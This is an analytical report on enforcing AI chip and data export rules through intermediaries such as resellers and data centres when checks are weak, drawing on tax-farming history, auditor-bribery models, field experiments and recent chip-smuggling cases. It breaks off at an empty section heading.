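# Enforcing rules on AI compute and data through intermediaries when checks are weak

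## Authority, intermediary and target: the basic arrangement

Governments often enforce rules through parties other than the ones whose conduct they want to change. Banks look for signs of money laundering among their customers, airlines check passengers' identities, and employers deduct income tax before paying wages. In the last few years governments have extended this method to artificial intelligence, particularly to two of its inputs, data and compute (the processing capacity of AI chips, whether a developer owns or rents it). A well-known weakness of the method is that the intermediaries need watching too, which is hard to do for chips and data.

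A recent US export rule shows the arrangement fairly clearly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency in the US Department of Commerce, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. It mainly concerns companies based in China or with an ultimate parent there, but it also covers Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. Export rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to these companies. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said it was going further because companies could get round those restrictions by using the chips remotely through data centres in third countries.

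Suppose a US designer sells a batch of chips to a server maker, which builds them into machines and sells these to a reseller. The reseller delivers them to a data centre in a third country, which rents capacity to a company whose parent is based in Shenzhen. The renter never touches a chip and may never deal with the Bureau, so the Bureau places duties on everyone else in the chain. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies like this renter access to more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the US measure of a chip's power: trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026),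 relaying a TechCrunch report, equates the threshold with about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, a small number compared with the thousands or tens of thousands used to train leading models.

The seller cannot protect itself by declining to ask, because "knowledge" in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, according to the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The Bureau therefore expects the seller to obtain and keep records of the data centre's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns it. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the seller must treat that as a red flag and resolve it before shipping. If the sale needs no licence, the seller must still warn the buyer that a later switch to the restricted use will need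 one. Whoever holds the chips when their use changes is responsible for getting that licence, whether or not it took part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The three roles

Textbook accounts of regulation describe two parties, one that makes a rule and one that must obey it. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third. In its regulator-intermediary-target model, a regulator influences the target's behaviour through a go-between, which can be anyone, including a certification company, a campaign group, an international body or even a state. This report's terms closely follow that model. The authority is the government or treaty body that sets an obligation and wants it met. The target is the party whose conduct the obligation is meant to change, such as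 a chip buyer, an AI developer or a user of data. An intermediary is a party between the two that has to collect, control, check or report something on the authority's behalf.

In the chip example, the Bureau is the authority, the renter is the target, and the designer, server maker, reseller and data centre are all intermediaries. Real cases are less tidy, as Abbott and colleagues acknowledge. Intermediaries form chains, and each depends partly on what the one before or after it chooses to disclose. A single firm can also hold two roles. The data centre is an intermediary because it has to screen its customers, but it is also a target because it needs its own licence to keep serving a restricted company above the threshold. Governments can be intermediaries too. The Bureau has announced that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and it lists import restrictions and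 new licence requirements among the possible consequences. A host government that responds by tightening its own supervision of data centres is doing some of the Bureau's enforcement.

Economists would more often use the principal-agent model here, in which a principal hires an agent and worries about whether the agent will do the work. Abbott and colleagues object that this model concentrates on the principal and the agent and largely assumes that the agent can manage the target. Including the target is important for chips and data because the target is usually the intermediary's customer and has money to offer it.

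Intermediaries also differ in how willing they are. *Two logics of indirect governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) separates delegation, where a principal acts through an agent, from orchestration, where a governor works through an intermediary that it does not command and must enlist by softer means such as support or endorsement. The November rule fits neither category especially well. No data centre volunteered to screen tenants for the US government, and the Bureau does not pay for the screening, but data centres get continued access to American chips in return. "Conscription" is probably the more accurate word, although "delegation" is the usual one and is adequate here.

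### Why authorities delegate

An authority delegates because an intermediary is better placed to act. For chips and data, the intermediary's advantage tends to be that it holds the records, physically controls the chips or data, or operates where the authority has no jurisdiction.

The case for relying on records is strongest for compute providers, the firms that run data centres and make the capacity available to AI developers. According to Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, these firms already collect data on customers and workloads for billing, managing hardware and meeting other legal duties. They argue that this information is probably enough to distinguish a large training run, in which a developer builds a model, from inference, in which a finished model answers queries, and to estimate how much compute each has used. Without these records, an authority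 would have to install its own meters. However, Heim and colleagues list making this classification robust against customers who disguise their work among the problems still to solve. An authority can also cover much of the field by dealing with a small number of providers, because one provider typically serves several AI firms and far fewer companies can host frontier AI work than hold banking licences.

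Physical control is simpler, because a chip seller can decline to ship and a data centre can close a customer's account without waiting for a court. This control passes along the supply chain with the hardware. Once chips have left the warehouse, their designer ordinarily has little control over them, and the data centre has a great deal. That seems to be why the Bureau imposed duties on later holders as well as on the first seller.

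Jurisdiction is another reason to work through intermediaries. US officials have no general right to enter a data centre in another country and read its customer list, but the operator wants its next shipment, and the seller can withhold it until the operator answers questions about its customers. How far the law lets the Bureau use this leverage is debatable. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the Bureau used to advise that a company providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules, since it ships nothing to the user. The Bureau had also backed a bill to widen its statutory powers, apparently because it believed it needed them.

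Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal sort what intermediaries can offer into operational capacity, expertise, independence and legitimacy. A chip seller or data centre has plenty of operational capacity and expertise, but very little independence from the target, whose payments keep it in business. The commercial relationship that gives it records and control also gives it a reason to be lenient. Their companion paper, *Enriching the RIT framework*, concludes that intermediaries are essential to extending the reach of regulation but complicate it by bringing their own goals. Rulers who sold private contractors the right to collect taxes also had to deal with intermediaries pursuing their own goals.

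### What an intermediary can do for an authority

"Enforcement" covers several jobs that an authority can delegate one by one. Heim and colleagues distinguish securing (protecting models and data from theft), record keeping, verifying and enforcing, and they treat reporting to the government separately. A slightly different division suits chips and data together, in which an intermediary may have to collect, withhold, check, report or punish.

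Collecting means gathering and keeping something the authority wants, which is money for a tax and mostly records of who used what for compute. Checking means testing whether what a customer says about itself is true. Withholding means refusing goods or access until the customer meets a condition, as the chip seller must when a data centre will not answer its questions. Reporting means passing information to the authority. The November rule requires this for some exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a raised risk of diversion, meaning the movement of a controlled chip to a user or place the authority has not allowed. Exports to these countries now need a licence unless the recipient is a US-based company or has a US-based parent, and exporters who rely on that exemption must file monthly reports giving the parties, their ultimate parents, the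 destination, the quantity and the TPP. Punishing means imposing a penalty after a breach. Heim and colleagues would let compute providers do some of this by restricting a rule-breaker's access. Under the November rule, the government keeps the heavier penalties, including placement on the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled goods.

An intermediary can do one of these tasks without doing the others. A firm can keep records for years without sending them to anyone, and Heim and colleagues think that in many cases it should release them only in answer to a warrant or some other existing legal power. They suggest mandatory reporting for narrower cases, such as a very large training run. A data centre already needs usage logs for billing, so keeping them costs almost nothing extra, but it loses rent when it turns away a tenant. An authority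 should therefore be slow to infer from tidy records that a firm is also refusing the customers it should.

### Why chips are easier to control than data

Compute appeals to regulators because of its physical properties. Heim and colleagues call computing hardware detectable, excludable and quantifiable. A large data centre is hard to hide, its owner can keep people from using it, and officials can write a number for its capacity into a rule. An hour of chip time that goes to one customer is also unavailable to another, whereas information is not used up in this way. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so a count of them has to start in only a few places.

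The weakness is that chips can be used remotely. According to a second National Law Review article, *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips in the middle of this decade, but they could apparently rent time on them elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers. All of those chips might have been at the locations listed in their export papers, but physical checks on a chip cannot establish who is using it. A data centre can change tenants overnight without moving a server, which is why the November rule applies to changes of use as well as to shipments.

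Unlike chips, data gives inspectors no physical stock to count against a fixed total. Someone who copies a file still has the original, so finding the original in place doesn't show whether copies exist. Logs may record copying, but the company under suspicion usually keeps them. Deletion is even harder to confirm, because an inspector would have to establish that no copy exists anywhere. Control over chips doesn't fill much of this gap. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a compute provider could probably tell how much computation a customer had done, but would need direct access to the customer's code and data to establish what kind of data the customer had used for training.

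A trained model raises both problems, because making it takes a great deal of countable compute, but the finished model is a file like any other. The November rule partly accounts for this. On Jones Day's reading, it also requires a licence when remote access is used to train or supply models for restricted companies, so a data centre operator may have to ask both who its tenant is and where the tenant's model is going.

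### Verification, evasion and resistance

Verifying a claim means obtaining evidence that it is true without relying on the word of the party making it. Much of the checking in the chip example does not meet this standard. The seller holds records of the data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre wrote those records itself, from forms that the customers filled in, they contain only the parties' own statements, and the Bureau can confirm only that the seller has them on file.

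Verification is weak when checks are rare, easy to deceive, or run by someone who benefits from a clean result. The third problem is common in export control. For example, a US rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) sets conditions for licensing some chip exports to China, including that the ultimate consignee, the company that finally receives the chips, run rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. This makes the buyer responsible for preventing misuse by its own customers. The buyer may do this honestly, but the authority can't know unless someone else checks.

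Targets and intermediaries that do not want to comply have two broad options, evasion and resistance. Evasion means secretly breaking the rule while appearing to comply. For example, a renter might put a shell company between itself and its Chinese parent, or a data centre might accept an ownership form it has good reason to doubt. Resistance means openly opposing the obligation or its checks through refusal, lobbying, litigation or counter-legislation, as when a trade association uses the rule's 60-day comment period to attack the 12 million threshold. Unlike resistance, successful evasion leaves no public record, so a year without detected violations could mean that everyone complied or that the authority's checks were too weak to catch anyone.

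Some conduct falls outside both terms. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones that pool their resources, and Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves restricted customers from the rest. A firm that openly rearranges its sites to stay under the limit has avoided the rule lawfully. Refusing to answer is also ambiguous, because a data centre that will not name its tenants may be protecting their confidentiality, objecting to American jurisdiction or hiding a prohibited customer. The seller cannot tell which, and the Bureau does not ask it to, because the sale cannot go ahead without enough information to clear the red flag.

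## Why a poorly checked intermediary evades or colludes

For centuries, rulers relied on private tax collectors whom they usually could not watch closely, and they tried several ways of paying them. Each gave collectors a different reason to serve the treasury, cheat it or take too much from taxpayers, so the results help show how intermediaries behave when checks are weak.

### Paying the tax collector

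Under tax farming, a private contractor (the tax farmer) pays the treasury a fixed sum for the right to collect a tax in a given area for a given period, and keeps everything collected above that sum. Some rulers instead gave collectors a share of the takings. Modern states mostly pay officials a salary that does not depend on how much they collect.

Suppose a merchant owes 100 livres in duty and offers the collector a bribe to ignore it. A tax farmer on a fixed-sum contract would give up the full 100 by agreeing, so he will refuse anything less, and the merchant has no reason to offer more. A collector on a 10% share gives up only 10 livres, so any bribe between 10 and 100 leaves both men better off at the treasury's expense. A salaried official loses nothing unless someone catches him, and may accept a very small bribe. The fixed-sum contract therefore protects the treasury from bribery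 even if the treasury checks nothing and doesn't know how much tax came in.

Taxpayers pay for this convenience. A tax farmer keeps every extra livre he collects, whether or not anyone owed it, and he has little reason to care how a merchant's business does after his lease ends. The treasury also loses out when it sets the price of the lease, because the farmer knows more about the tax and gains by exaggerating the risk of a bad year. A salaried official has much less reason to overcharge, although he may still do so if he can pocket the difference.

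France ran the best-known system of this kind. From 1726 a single company, the ferme générale, leased the right to collect customs duties and many indirect taxes, including the hated salt tax, under six-year contracts. It had about forty partners and nearly 25,000 agents, some in armed brigades that hunted smugglers. On the eve of the Revolution it supplied more than half of public revenue. The public resented its profits, its secret contract terms and the violence of its agents. The government moved some way towards salaries, giving managers fixed pay from 1769 and capping the partners' surplus in 1780, but the revolutionaries still abolished the company and in May 1794 guillotined 28 of its former members, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier.

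A letter by Voltaire suggests how incentives worked at the end of a tax collector's contract. In December 1775, the tax farmers were about to lose their authority in the district around his estate. With two weeks left, their armed agents stopped vehicles, forced their way into houses and made peasants buy them off. Voltaire thought it very strange that the company allowed this so close to the end. It is probably less strange in economic terms, since a collector who is about to lose the business has no future income to protect.

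Each year the Dutch Republic auctioned the right to collect many of its indirect taxes to the highest bidders, known as tax farmers. It did this partly to limit local governments' influence over collection and partly because a collector working for himself would be diligent. Popular anger at the tax farmers grew into a revolt in 1748, after which the Republic largely gave up tax farming and appointed its own collectors. This dealt with the main grievance, but the authorities now had to supervise the collectors themselves.

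Governments still sometimes accept a fixed sum because they cannot monitor. In 1999 the tax authority of Bangladesh was struggling to track manufacturers' cigarette production and sales. It agreed with the manufacturers on a minimum monthly payment of value-added tax and in return withdrew its physical monitoring.

None of these contracts fits AI chips well. A tax farmer earns more by collecting more, but an export-control agency wants a chip seller to turn down profitable sales, and the seller earns nothing for doing that well. The seller is most like the salaried official, with the premium a prohibited customer pays as the bribe. The closest equivalent to the tax farmer's fixed payment would be a bond, which the seller deposits in advance and forfeits if it breaks the rule. Without something like a bond, the authority has to rely on the threat of punishment.

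### When evasion pays

Consider a reseller that could sell a batch of chips to a prohibited buyer at a premium. Let G be the extra profit from the sale, p the probability that the authority catches and punishes the reseller, F the fine, and V the future profit that the reseller would lose as a result, for example because suppliers stop dealing with it. A reseller that cares only about money compares the gain with the expected loss, so evasion pays when

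G > p × (F + V)

Dividing both sides by F + V gives a break-even probability of G / (F + V). If the chance of punishment is lower than this, the intermediary can expect a net gain from evading.

In an example with invented numbers, a reseller can divert 1,000 chips and earn an extra margin of $10,000 on each, so G is $10 million. If the authority catches it, the reseller pays a $15 million fine and loses future business worth $35 million, a total of $50 million. The break-even probability is 10/50, or 20%. If the authority catches only one such diversion in ten, the reseller gains $10 million against an expected loss of $5 million, and a purely self-interested manager would go ahead.

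It is easy to overestimate p because it is the product of several probabilities. Suppose the authority inspects 40% of resellers, an inspection of a guilty reseller uncovers the diversion half the time (depending largely on how many chips the inspector samples), and the authority proves and punishes three-quarters of the cases it uncovers. None of these figures seems especially low, but their product is 15%, which is below the break-even point.

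The result also depends heavily on who the reseller is and how much it diverts. The table varies the example, again with invented figures.

| Variation | Gain from the sale | Loss if caught | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $10m | $50m | 20% |
| The authority also confiscates the gain | $10m | $60m | 17% |
| The reseller has no future business to lose | $10m | $15m | 67% |
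| The reseller diverts 3,000 chips and faces the same penalty | $30m | $50m | 60% |
| A shell company has $5m left when caught and no future business | $10m | $5m | None: evasion pays even if detection is certain |

A shell company is the hardest intermediary to deter. Its owners can pay themselves the profit and leave the authority an empty firm to punish, so a larger fine makes no difference. A bond would help, because the authority would already hold the money. A long-established distributor has much more to lose, which gives the authority a reason to prefer large intermediaries that expect to stay in the business for a long time. However, this preference creates another problem when the authority comes to rely on them.

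The condition leaves out a good deal. Many managers obey the law without making this calculation, and employees who object to a scheme can refuse to take part or report it. Managers also act on their own estimate of the chance of being caught, which may be well above or below the true figure. The condition is still useful for judging a proposed penalty, because the effect of a maximum fine depends on how often the authority catches offenders and how much they can pay.

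### Paying off the inspector

An authority often relies on a paid inspector to detect violations, and the inspector may collude with the firm it inspects. The standard economic analysis of this problem is Tirole (1986), *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. In Tirole's model, a principal employs a supervisor to observe an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence, which it can hide but cannot forge, and the agent may pay it not to report what it found. A bribed supervisor reports finding nothing, so the principal cannot distinguish it from an honest supervisor who found nothing. To prevent such deals, the principal must make reporting the evidence worth at least as much to the supervisor as the agent would pay to hide it.

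The same reasoning applies when the authority sometimes checks the inspector's work. Suppose the inspector has found the diverted chips. Let L be the firm's total loss if the inspector reports them (F + V in the earlier condition), r any reward the inspector gets for reporting, q the probability that a second check exposes a cover-up, and K the inspector's loss if it does.

A firm that pays a bribe still faces a probability q of losing L, so the most it will pay is (1 − q) × L. An inspector who takes the bribe gives up r and risks K, so the least it will accept is r + q × K. There is room for a deal when

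(1 − q) × L > r + q × K

This example uses the $50 million loss from the reseller example and adds more invented figures. The inspector works for a flat fee with no reward for finding anything, its licence is worth $5 million, and the authority rechecks 20% of inspections with perfect accuracy. The firm would pay up to $40 million for silence, and the inspector would accept anything above $1 million. To leave no bribe that both would accept, the authority would have to offer the inspector a $39 million reward or recheck about 91% of inspections.

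A higher fine doesn't help here, because it raises the bribe the firm is willing to pay but not the minimum the inspector would accept. If the firm's loss doubled to $100 million, its maximum bribe would rise to $80 million and the inspector's minimum would still be $1 million.

A corrupt inspector can still deter a firm if the bribe is large enough, because the bribe is also a cost to the firm. If the inspector can extract the full $40 million, a firm that it catches expects to lose $50 million, counting the 20% chance that the second check exposes it anyway. This is no better for the firm than an honest report. If the bribe is only $1 million, the firm's expected loss falls to $11 million, and the break-even probability of the inspector finding the chips rises from 20% to about 91%.

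Inspectors tend to need little inducement to stay silent when the firms they inspect choose and pay them. An inspector who reports a violation loses the client, so r is negative, and the firm can usually hire a rival known to be more lenient. The ordinary fee and the prospect of further work are enough, so no separate bribe is needed. Chip sellers whose own sales staff screen customers are in a similar position.

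Large rewards for finding violations also have a drawback. Tirole assumes that the supervisor cannot invent evidence. An inspector who could invent it would have much the same incentive as the tax farmer, and honest firms would have to pay the inspector to leave them alone.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on inspectors who depend on their clients comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors found work and who paid them.

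Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had hired private auditors, who visited three times a year and sent their readings to the regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at the textile plants that made up most of the sample. This gap suggests that auditors often skipped measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

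The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly moved about half of them to a new system in which plants could no longer choose their auditor. Instead, the researchers assigned one at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew there would be backchecks, but not where. In the second year, their pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

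To measure how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants that had stayed in it. For suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported 73% of readings just under the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it) and 7% above it. The colleges found 19% just under the limit and 59% above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

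The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement is unlikely to be just a result of the experiment attracting better auditors. But some false reporting remained. Auditors under the new system still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

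Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit. It issued closure notices or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly at plants that had reason to expect a serious penalty.

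The plants received all the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the researchers introduced pay for accuracy. This is some separate evidence that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors could pocket higher pay without doing more work if nobody rechecked them, and backchecks would achieve little if auditors could still win clients through a reputation for leniency.

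The bribery condition suggests that the Gujarat reform also succeeded because little money was at stake. The 45,000-rupee fee was worth about $900 at the time, and the plants were small or medium-sized, so the two sides didn't have tens of millions of dollars to bargain over. A 20% backcheck rate worked well there, but in the invented chip example it left a huge range of bribes that would profit both sides. It's also unclear how long the gains would have lasted. The study ran for two years and acknowledges that backcheckers might eventually have started colluding with auditors.

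### Third-party reports in Denmark and Chile

An authority can also seek information from someone who gains little by lying. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied this in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, using a Danish tax experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. They randomly selected half for thorough audits and did not audit the rest. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

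The 2010 working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* reports that the audits found people evading tax on only 0.3% of income that a third party also reported to the tax office, but on 37% of income that they alone reported. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so most Danes had little opportunity to cheat.

Danish honesty can't easily explain a gap this large, although the comparison is imperfect. People with a lot of self-reported income, such as the self-employed, may differ from employees in other ways. Third-party reports would also miss cash wages that an employer never declares, so the 0.3% figure doesn't rule out collusion between employers and workers. Still, an employer usually gains little by understating a worker's pay, because it can deduct wages from its taxable income. In a large firm, many people would also have to keep the secret.

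Value-added tax gives buyer and seller opposing interests. Suppose a mill sells flour to a bakery. The mill owes tax on the sale, so it would like to report a low figure. The bakery can deduct that tax from its own bill, so it wants an invoice for the full amount. If the mill hides the sale and the bakery claims the deduction, the tax office can see the mismatch. This check stops working when the bakery sells a loaf to a shopper, who can deduct nothing and has no particular reason to ask for a receipt.

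*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) tested this mechanism in Chile through two randomised experiments among more than 400,000 firms. Warning firms of closer monitoring had less effect on transactions that already left a paper trail, which suggests that the trail had been deterring evasion before the warning. When the tax office announced an audit of a firm, that firm's suppliers also started paying more tax, probably because they expected the audit to expose sales they had not declared.

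A paper trail is less effective when two firms agree to keep a sale off both sets of books or produce matching false invoices. The tax gives them opposing interests over a single invoice, but they may still do better by cheating together and splitting the proceeds.

### What carries over to compute and data

The lesson from Gujarat about who chooses and pays the auditor probably carries over best, since it isn't specific to pollution. A data centre inspector who relies on the operator for repeat business has the same reason to be lenient. An authority could assign inspectors at random, pay them from a levy on all operators and have someone else repeat a share of their inspections. It would need enough qualified people with no other ties to the industry, and they may be hard to find. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms and a separate group of engineering colleges to check them, but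 people who understand large AI clusters tend to work for the companies that build or rent them.

Backchecks work only partly for AI compute and data. A college could measure a plant's effluent ten days after the auditor did because the plant was still discharging it. An inspector can likewise return to a data centre and count the chips again. But last month's computation is over, and the remaining evidence is mostly records the operator controls. Backchecks help even less with data that was supposed to be deleted, because a second inspector is no better able than the first to find a hidden copy.

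The Danish result depends on the third party having little at stake, but a data centre relies on payments from the tenant it reports on. Electricity suppliers or freight companies might be better equivalents, because their revenue depends much less on who ultimately uses the chips. Their records would be more trustworthy but less informative. An electricity bill can show that a building draws far more power than its declared chips need, but not which company is logging in from abroad.

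Chip sales already produce something like the Chilean paper trail, because the designer, server maker, reseller and data centre each record transactions with the next firm in the chain. An authority that matched these records could find chips that left one firm's books and never appeared on another's. But buyer and seller do not have opposing interests here. A smuggler and a complicit reseller both want the paperwork to name the same harmless end user, so their records will agree. An authority would have to create opposing interests itself, for instance by making warranty service or software updates depend on the buyer registering each chip accurately. Remote access is also difficult to check because a customer who rents compute, like the shopper buying a loaf, has no reason to correct the data centre's account.

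The harm from a missed violation may also be very different for AI compute. Pollution and tax evasion consist of many separate breaches, so cutting false reports by 80% is an excellent result. That might not be good enough if the authority mainly fears one large cluster in the wrong hands. The studies also took place within one country, where officials could disconnect a plant's electricity or demand a taxpayer's books. A US agency has no such powers over a data centre in Malaysia.

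### When the authority cannot do without the intermediary

A threat to stop doing business with an intermediary works only if the authority would be willing to carry it out. In the reseller example, $35 million of the $50 million loss was future business. If the authority needs that reseller, the reseller may reasonably expect to keep the business whatever it does. Only the $15 million fine then deters it, and the break-even probability rises from 20% to 67%.

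Credit rating agencies, for example, are private firms that grade how likely a borrower is to repay. US regulators used these grades in decisions such as how much capital a bank must hold against a bond. *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries* (Kruck, 2017) describes the agencies as intermediaries that the regulators strengthened over several decades and then could not easily weaken.

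Regulators began relying on credit ratings in the 1930s and did so more widely from the 1970s, when financial markets became more complex and regulators lacked the staff to assess every security themselves. By 2004 at least eight federal statutes, about fifty federal regulations and more than a hundred state laws and regulations referred to ratings. Over the same period, rating agencies came to earn most of their income from the borrowers whose debt they graded. Moody's, S&P and Fitch held about 95% of the global market.

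This gave the agencies the same conflict of interest as the Gujarat auditors. The agencies replied that they would not flatter clients because their business depended on a reputation for accuracy. Kruck is sceptical, partly because they faced so little competition. But more competition might not have helped, as borrowers could then have shopped around for the most generous agency. In the years before 2008, the agencies badly underestimated the risk of complex mortgage-backed securities, which contributed to that year's financial crisis.

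The US Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which required federal agencies to stop relying on ratings within a year and find other measures of risk. Early that year, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, contained about 2,000 references to ratings. Regulators soon postponed the deadline, and by the end of 2016 they had implemented fewer than half of the Act's requirements on rating agencies.

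The alternatives all had serious problems. Regulators could have dropped risk-based rules and required the same capital for every asset of a given type, but earlier such rules had encouraged banks to buy riskier assets. Some rules did let banks grade their own investments, but this made the target its own intermediary, and smaller banks were poorly equipped to do it. A public rating agency would have been expensive, and the Federal Reserve said that supervisors generally lacked the resources to rate individual assets across hundreds of institutions. Decades of reliance on private ratings had given the government little reason to build that capacity.

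Even if regulators had withdrawn all official recognition, the agencies might not have suffered much, because investors had come to rely on ratings too. Moody's revenue grew from $1.8 billion in 2008 to $3.5 billion in 2015. Regulators settled for closer supervision, including registration, disclosure of methods and greater legal liability, but still let borrowers pay for ratings. Kruck suggests that supervision may have strengthened the agencies' position by making them look flawed but indispensable.

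Kruck generalizes from this case, predicting that an authority will find it harder to remove an intermediary that was powerful to begin with, received extensive responsibilities and has held them for a long time. The authority becomes more dependent the more it needs the intermediary's resources and the harder they are to replace. The qualities that make a capable intermediary attractive also make it hard to discipline later. One case can't establish how common this pattern is, and Kruck calls for comparisons with successful attempts to remove an intermediary.

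If the pattern holds for compute, an authority should be able to credibly threaten to punish a small reseller, since another can take over its customers. Cutting off a dominant chip designer or a very large cloud provider would be much harder, because the concentration that makes compute easy to regulate also leaves few replacements. The authority may also need such a firm to supply its military or to explain how the technology works.

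The authority is in some ways better placed with compute than with credit ratings. The large firms need export licences, so they and the government depend on each other, and the government can fine a company or bar it from particular markets without shutting it down. The arrangement is also still new, so an authority that wanted to avoid what happened with the rating agencies could train its own inspectors and keep its own records of chip sales now, before it has spent decades relying on the industry's.

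## Chip sellers and resellers as export-control gatekeepers

The Bureau of Industry and Security relies on chip sellers to question their customers and, for the most part, to check the answers. Recent smuggling cases give a fairly detailed picture of how this works in practice, although many of the allegations haven't yet gone to trial.

### From designer to end user

A company such as Nvidia or AMD designs an AI chip, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, usually makes it. The chip then goes through a server maker to a reseller, cloud company or data centre. US controls can apply to a chip that never enters the United States, because a special rule for advanced computing chips applies worldwide, wherever they are made (Tom's Hardware, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*).

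Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item's technical classification, its destination, the end user and the end use, according to a U.S. Department of Justice filing in a Texas smuggling case. The seller can classify its own product but has to learn the rest from the customer. The table shows roughly who asks for this information at each step.

| Step | What the seller or holder needs to find out | Main documents | Who checks the answer |
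|---|---|---|---|
| Designer sells to a server maker or cloud company | Who the buyer is and where the machines will run | Purchase order, buyer's certificate of use | The designer's own staff |
| Server maker sells to a reseller or data centre | Who the end user is and whether it has room and power for the servers | Purchase order, end-use certificate, data centre lease | The server maker's compliance team |
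| Exporter ships the servers | Whether this item needs a licence for this destination and user | Export declaration, invoice, any licence | Customs and Commerce Department agents, for some shipments |
| Reseller or data centre passes on the servers or rents them out | Who the next holder or tenant is and who owns it | Customer records, any re-export licence | The reseller or data centre itself |
| Servers are in place | Whether they are still there | Serial numbers, report of the site visit | The seller's staff, occasionally the Commerce Department |

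In an end-use certificate, the buyer states who will use the goods, where and for what, and usually promises not to pass them on without a licence. A false certificate helps prosecutors later because it shows that the buyer lied to get the goods, but requiring a certificate does little to stop someone who has already decided to lie.

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, acknowledged in writing that controlled products could not leave the United States without a licence but exported them anyway, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. His company, Hao Global, had been inactive since 2014 and operated from a vacant office suite. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and the company bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of Nvidia chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Hsu described one shipment as "Computer Servers" and sent it to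 Singapore and then Hong Kong. Commerce Department agents stopped another shipment, of 32 chips, in Atlanta. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of the chips reached China.

Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in what the local US attorney called the first conviction for diverting AI chips. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the attorney describing Hao Global as a shell company with virtually no assets, funded by more than $50 million in transfers that investigators traced to China. A fine barely deters a company with so little to lose. The supplier in North Carolina was in a better position to stop the sale, since a sudden order for AI chips from a dormant company ought to raise questions.

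### What a seller has to know

When a sale needs no licence for the stated destination, the seller is generally responsible for later diversion only if it had "knowledge" that it would happen. As with the November rule, knowledge includes being aware that diversion is highly probable, and officials can infer this awareness when a seller consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids them.

A seller that sees nothing suspicious can normally take the customer at its word. But if it sees what the Bureau calls a red flag, a sign that the goods may be going somewhere they shouldn't, it has to look into it. If it can't find a satisfactory explanation, it must stop the sale or ask the Bureau for permission. The Bureau's examples include a customer that won't discuss the end use, an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, and a freight company named as the final destination. The Bureau's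 May 2025 guidance on AI chips also counts it as a warning sign if a data centre can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers.

The standard still leaves a lot to the seller's judgement, and the seller loses money whenever it rejects a buyer's explanation or asks a question that uncovers a problem. The rule against deliberate avoidance is meant to remove the advantage of staying ignorant, but to enforce it the Bureau has to show what a particular company noticed or chose not to notice. Emails may show this, but usually long after the chips have been shipped.

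### Who visits the warehouse

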